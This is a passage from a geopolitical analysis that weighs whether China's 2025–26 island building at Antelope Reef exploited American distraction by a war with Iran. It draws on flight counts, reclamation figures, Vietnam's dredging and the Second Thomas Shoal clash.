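| January 2026 | An access way, vehicle berths and new land appear | 102 flights |
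| February 2026 | More than 20 dredgers at work | 72 flights; American forces gather near Iran and attack on the 28th |
| March 2026 | About 1,490 acres of new land and over 50 small buildings | 120 flights; Vietnam protests |
| April to June 2026 | Two concrete plants start up | Washington tries to reassure its Asian allies |
| July to September 2026 | Dredgers gone by 8 July; runway work visible in August | China and the Philippines clash at Second Thomas Shoal on 20 July |

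### Pace and size

A project that began before the war could still have grown or sped up because of it. The land area is the easiest thing to check. AMTI published its figure of 1,490 acres in mid-March, at most three weeks into the war and about fifteen weeks after the main fleet set out. If China built at a steady pace, it would have made no more than a fifth of that land, or about 300 acres, after the war began.

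The true share is probably smaller, because the dredgers had nearly covered the reef before the war. The Maritime Executive's *China is dredging out another island outpost in the South China Sea* (2026) reported this on 15 February. It cites the Open Source Centre, a research group, which counted 22 dredgers on 11 February and put their progress at more than 50 acres a day. Some reports from that month give a larger area than AMTI does, 15 square kilometres (about 3,700 acres), because, as Powell explains, they include dredged basins as well as new land.

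The finished island measured 1,458 acres in August, 32 fewer than in March, a difference small enough to be measurement error. China may have used the dredgers in the spring to raise the surface or deepen the harbour, but it did not extend the island over more of the reef in the first five months of the war. If America's absence led China to build a bigger island, China must have enlarged the plan before the war began.

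Pace is harder to judge. The War Zone's *China's massive new artificial island in the South China Sea emerges* (2026) notes that China's earlier artificial islands in the Spratlys, further south, took several years, which makes Antelope look rushed. But the comparison depends on which stage of construction is used. China began dredging at Mischief Reef in the Spratlys in early 2015, and a civilian airliner landed on its new runway in July 2016, about eighteen months later. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese work gathering pace on Antelope Reef in South China Sea* (2026), the runway at Antelope should be ready by mid-2027, eighteen to twenty months after work began. China built Mischief Reef while Washington was publicly telling it to stop, and it doesn't seem to be building Antelope any faster.

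The Straits Times' headline describes work that sped up in September, when barges were delivering gravel and crews were compacting the ground. The war was then seven months old, so the speed-up did not coincide with the start of the distraction. Crews also need solid land before they can build a runway, and construction generally looks busier once concrete work can begin.

### What the flight counts show

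The claim that American surveillance fell comes from a Beijing think tank, the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative (SCSPI). RANE's *U.S. reconnaissance flights in the South China Sea drop 30% in February* (2026) takes SCSPI's winter figures from the South China Morning Post, while the March figure comes from the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. Ta Nea is a shaky source for numbers, since it also gives the reclaimed area as 1,490 stremmata, a Greek unit about a quarter the size of an acre, when AMTI's figure was in acres.

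*An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea* (2026), the annual review by the think tank SCSPI, gives a baseline of about 1,200 flights in 2025, slightly more than in 2024.

| Period | Flights | Flights per day |
|---|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 100 | 3.3 |
| December 2025 | 102 | 3.3 |
| January 2026 | 102 | 3.3 |
| February 2026 | 72 | 2.6 |
| March 2026 | 120 | 3.9 |

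The reported 30% fall in February is 22% after adjusting for the shorter month. At the 2025 rate, February would have had about 92 flights. If flights occurred independently, a month would have about one chance in fifty of seeing 72 or fewer, so such a month would occur roughly every five years. But flights come in clusters, such as when a squadron rotates in or a typhoon grounds aircraft, so low months are probably more common than that.

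The fall in flights also came before the war, which began on 28 February, when the month's flights were nearly over. Ta Nea attributes the fall to forces that America moved after the fighting started. RANE more carefully points to the deployment before the war, the largest to the Middle East in decades, and notes a similar dip during the brief conflict with Iran in June 2025. It adds that Washington may have wanted calm before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, and that Japan, Australia and New Zealand may have taken over some of the monitoring.

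The count was higher in March, the first full month of war, than in January. If these flights measure American attention, the gap in attention lasted about four weeks and closed just as the war began in earnest. The monthly average from December to March was 99, almost exactly the 2025 level.

SCSPI's *US Close-in Reconnaissance over the South China Sea Increased Sharply in July* (2020) drew on commercial receivers that pick up the position signals aircraft broadcast. Such counts miss aircraft whose crews have switched off their transponders, so a fall may mean fewer flights or more secretive ones. SCSPI also doesn't count satellites.

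None of this mattered much for detecting the island, because a private analyst spotted it and AMTI measured it from pictures that anyone could buy. Detection was almost certain throughout, so the war could have helped China only by making a response less likely.

### Foresight and the freedom to wait

China could have dredged Antelope Reef at any time in the previous fifty years, so it was free to choose its moment, but nobody in Beijing could have known in October that the United States would attack Iran on 28 February. The American deployment was plain to see by early February, and China might have added dredgers in response, but much of the dredging fleet had left port in December.

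Chinese planners could reasonably have expected the United States to be busy *somewhere*. SCSPI describes American forces in 2025 as overstretched by events in the Caribbean and the Middle East. In Global Times' *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks*, SCSPI's director, Hu Bo, says American activity has moderated as resources go to other hotspots. These accounts make a better case for exploitation than the war does, because they place the strain on American forces before the dredging.

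It also makes the claim almost impossible to refute. The possible distractions in October 2025 alone include the government shutdown, the Caribbean and the aftermath of the June strikes on Iran. An analyst who chooses the distraction after seeing the start date can always find one that fits. Hu's own think tank also found that the United States flew more reconnaissance missions and held more exercises with allies in 2025 than in 2024, although the number of publicised challenges in which its warships sailed close to Chinese-held islands stayed at two.

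### What China did elsewhere

Chinese forces were less active around Taiwan, where the United States is the main restraint on them. If American distraction had emboldened China, they should have been more active there. Connell and Walberg (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, March 2026 Update*, report 173 Chinese military flights around the island in March, 60% fewer than a year earlier, and thirteen days from late February to mid-March with almost none. According to Taiwan Security Monitor (2026), every month from January to October had fewer flights than the same month of 2025.

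The lull has several possible causes. Connell and Walberg note that it coincided with China's annual legislative session and followed the dismissal of two senior military leaders in January. The Strategist's *China's air force has gone quiet around Taiwan* points out that the flights stopped just before the attack on Iran and that Chinese aircraft kept training over the South China Sea, so a fuel shortage is an unlikely cause. Some Taiwanese officials thought Xi wanted a good atmosphere for his summit with Trump. Whatever the cause, China did not use the war's first weeks to increase pressure on Taiwan.

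In the South China Sea, by contrast, ACLED's *Are tensions in the South China Sea rising?* (2026) recorded about four times as many Chinese exercises and force movements in April to June as in the previous three months. ACLED counts conflict events around the world, so its figures don't depend on either navy. But the rise may have been seasonal, because the earlier quarter included the new year holiday and the legislative session. A comparison with the spring of 2025 would test this.

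Much of China's other maritime activity was growing before the war. Summaries in AMTI's *Features* report that the number of Chinese militia ships rose from an already high level in 2024 to a record in 2025, and that coast guard patrols shifted towards Scarborough Shoal, off the Philippines, in the same year. China also built three oil and gas platforms in the East China Sea over about a year. The building at Antelope Reef fits this longer trend better than a sudden response to the events of February 2026.

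### Reasons that have nothing to do with Iran

The most obvious alternative explanation is that China was responding to Vietnam. Vietnam began its current round of island building in the Spratlys in 2021, and since the start of 2025 it has extended the work to eight more outposts. Powell thinks Antelope let China respond in a place where it is stronger, and AMTI suggests that the building was "perhaps" meant mainly as a message to Hanoi. China could have responded to Vietnam before late 2025, but Vietnam's expansion that year is a plausible trigger.

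The movements of ships around the reef support this explanation. Seven militia vessels arrived on 2 December, just before the main dredging, and several moved west, towards Vietnam. In January China's largest coast guard ship sailed past the Paracels towards the Vietnamese coast. China was guarding the project against Vietnamese boats, which the war in Iran did not distract.

Preparation for a war over Taiwan could also explain the project. Ben Lewis, who runs a database on the Chinese military, told Reuters that China's top military commission had given the area more importance in the past year, largely because of Taiwan. Such preparation might have taken years. China sent more than 20 dredgers at once, with pipelines and a harbour design, which suggests officials approved the work well before December.

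China's public explanation helps less. In Radio Free Asia's *Vietnam protests China’s development of disputed reef in South China Sea* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman says the construction is necessary to improve living conditions and the local economy. State media also mention weather forecasting. Even if this is true, it doesn't explain why the work began in 2025.

### The best case on each side

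Those who suspect exploitation can argue that China used the war to push the project forward, even if the war didn't prompt the dredging. Building an island takes many decisions, and each one gives opponents another chance to object. China began the runway in August, five months into the war. AsiaOne's *New installations emerge on islet as China accelerates South China Sea build-up* (2026) reports that it was also building on nearby Yagong Island that month. Ta Nea, citing Stars and Stripes, says about a third of America's surface fleet had moved to the Middle East by the spring. A government that sees its main rival committed elsewhere can move to the next stage with less fear of sanctions or a naval challenge, and each stage makes the island harder to give up.

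The mild response is the best evidence for this view. Vietnam protested on 21 March. In 2020 Washington restricted trade with Chinese companies that helped build the Spratly islands, and it could have threatened to do so again. An administration fighting a war has fewer officials to spare for a reef, and it may want China's help, or at least its patience.

However, the war is only one possible reason for that mildness. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, March 20, 2026* (2026) describes a delayed summit and an unresolved trade dispute, and predicts that Beijing will exploit American discontent over the war in its negotiations. Trump would have had reasons to avoid a quarrel over a reef even if his fleet had stayed in the Pacific. Vietnam is itself dredging in the Spratlys, so it can't easily object to artificial islands on principle.

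The region was also less neglected than the size of the deployment suggests. CIL's *South China Sea News No. 149* (2026), a digest compiled at the National University of Singapore, records American, Japanese and Philippine ships training together there in the last week of February. CIL's *South China Sea News No. 152* (2026) mentions American efforts in April to reassure Asian allies. The war did give some governments a reason to be conciliatory. In late March the Philippines, which needed fuel, held its first high-level talks with China about the South China Sea since January 2025, and energy and fertiliser supplies were on the agenda because of the fighting, according to CIL's *SCS News No.150* (2026).

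The simplest argument for coincidence is that the United States did not stop China from creating 3,200 acres of land in the Spratlys when it had no war with Iran to distract it. It had even less reason to fight over a reef that China already held and that no American ally claims. If the chance that Washington would stop the work was 2% in peacetime, the war could have lowered it by two percentage points at most. With a threshold anywhere near the 20% used earlier, China would have gone ahead with or without the war.

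That argument is persuasive about the decision to build, but less so about the runway, missiles or bombers that may follow, because a rival that tolerates land reclamation might still penalize China for deploying weapons. On the present evidence, the war didn't prompt China to start the project or build a larger island. It may have softened the response, but nobody has shown that it changed the pace of construction.

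### The clash at Second Thomas Shoal

On 20 July 2026, Chinese and Philippine boats collided near Second Thomas Shoal in the Spratlys. The Philippines grounded an old warship there in 1999 and keeps a small garrison aboard as a tripwire. RANE's *China Philippines sailor injured in melee near Second Thomas Shoal* (2026) gives both versions. Manila says a Chinese coast guard boat refused to withdraw and rammed one of its navy's rubber boats, and a Chinese crewman hit a Filipino sailor on the head with a wooden baton. Beijing says the Philippine boats surrounded and rammed its boat and attacked first, with paddles and poles.

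The clash came almost five months after the war began, so it passes the test of order, but any other event that summer would too. The pace of confrontations gives little support to exploitation. RANE calls the clash the first reported violent confrontation between the two countries since December 2025, when Chinese water cannon injured three fishermen at Sabina Shoal. No such confrontation was therefore reported in the opening months of the war, when the United States was presumably busiest.

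China could foresee that the war would continue and could choose how many boats to send, but neither side could plan when a crewman would swing a baton. If Beijing had planned the fight and wanted to escape notice, it would have waited for the diplomats to leave, since a major diplomatic summit was about to open in Manila (DW, 2026). Two more clashes followed at Scarborough Shoal by Friday, while "the US flexed its presence" in the area, according to *Three clashes in a week escalate China-Philippines sea feud*, a Bloomberg report on gCaptain.

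The strongest argument for exploitation is that ACLED found more Chinese military and coast guard movements around Second Thomas Shoal and across the wider sea in the months before the fight. More boats make a collision more likely even if nobody orders one, so China could have used the war to crowd the shoal without planning the fight. We can't use Antelope Reef to judge whether it did, because the Philippines is an American treaty ally and Vietnam is not. American attention should matter more at Second Thomas Shoal, so a drop in it would be a more credible reason for China to push there.

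### Evidence that would settle it

A dated Chinese plan would be the best evidence. If officials approved an island of this size, with a runway due in mid-2027, before the summer of 2025, the war changed neither the size nor the runway date. If they revised the schedule in February and mentioned the American deployment, the case for exploitation would be about as strong as it is for Hitler's move into the Rhineland. Outsiders are unlikely to see either document soon, although a dredging company's contracts or accounts might reveal some of the dates.

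Satellite companies may already hold the next best evidence. An analyst could measure the new land and count the dredgers in each clear picture from December to March. A steady count through February would suggest China kept to a plan, while a jump in the fortnight after American ships left for the Middle East would suggest it hurried, particularly if it had pulled the extra dredgers off other jobs. The count of 22 on 11 February can't show a jump without a January figure to compare it with.

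American records could explain why the response was mild. If officials drafted sanctions on the dredging companies but shelved them because the staff were needed for Iran, then the war shielded the island-building from sanctions, even if China never counted on it. If they shelved the sanctions to save the summit, or never drafted any, the war mattered much less.

Observers can also make predictions now to test each explanation. If the war is allowing China to build, new projects should become rarer once American forces return to the Pacific. If China is responding to Vietnam, new projects should follow Vietnam's dredging instead. The runway is a poor test, since China would probably finish it in either case.

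### The cost of a wrong verdict

If Washington wrongly concludes that China exploited the war, it may keep ships in the Pacific that it needs elsewhere, to fill a gap in its presence that had no effect on the building at the reef. It may also expect the building to stop when the war ends, and overlook the rivalry with Vietnam that would keep it going. Chinese officials who had acted for other reasons would see a new American deployment as unprovoked and might respond with their own.

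Wrongly calling the timing of the building a coincidence would leave China free to do it again. China would have learned that it can build while American forces are away, and it might try Scarborough Shoal next, where an island would threaten a U.S. treaty ally. The error would also be slow to correct, because another expansion during another American war could look like a coincidence too.

The second mistake would probably do more harm at Scarborough than at Antelope, where the island already exists and no verdict will remove it. That is a reason to watch Scarborough closely, even on fairly weak suspicion. Checking southern Chinese ports every week for departing dredgers would cost far less than moving a carrier, and in December 2025 it would have given some warning of the main fleet.
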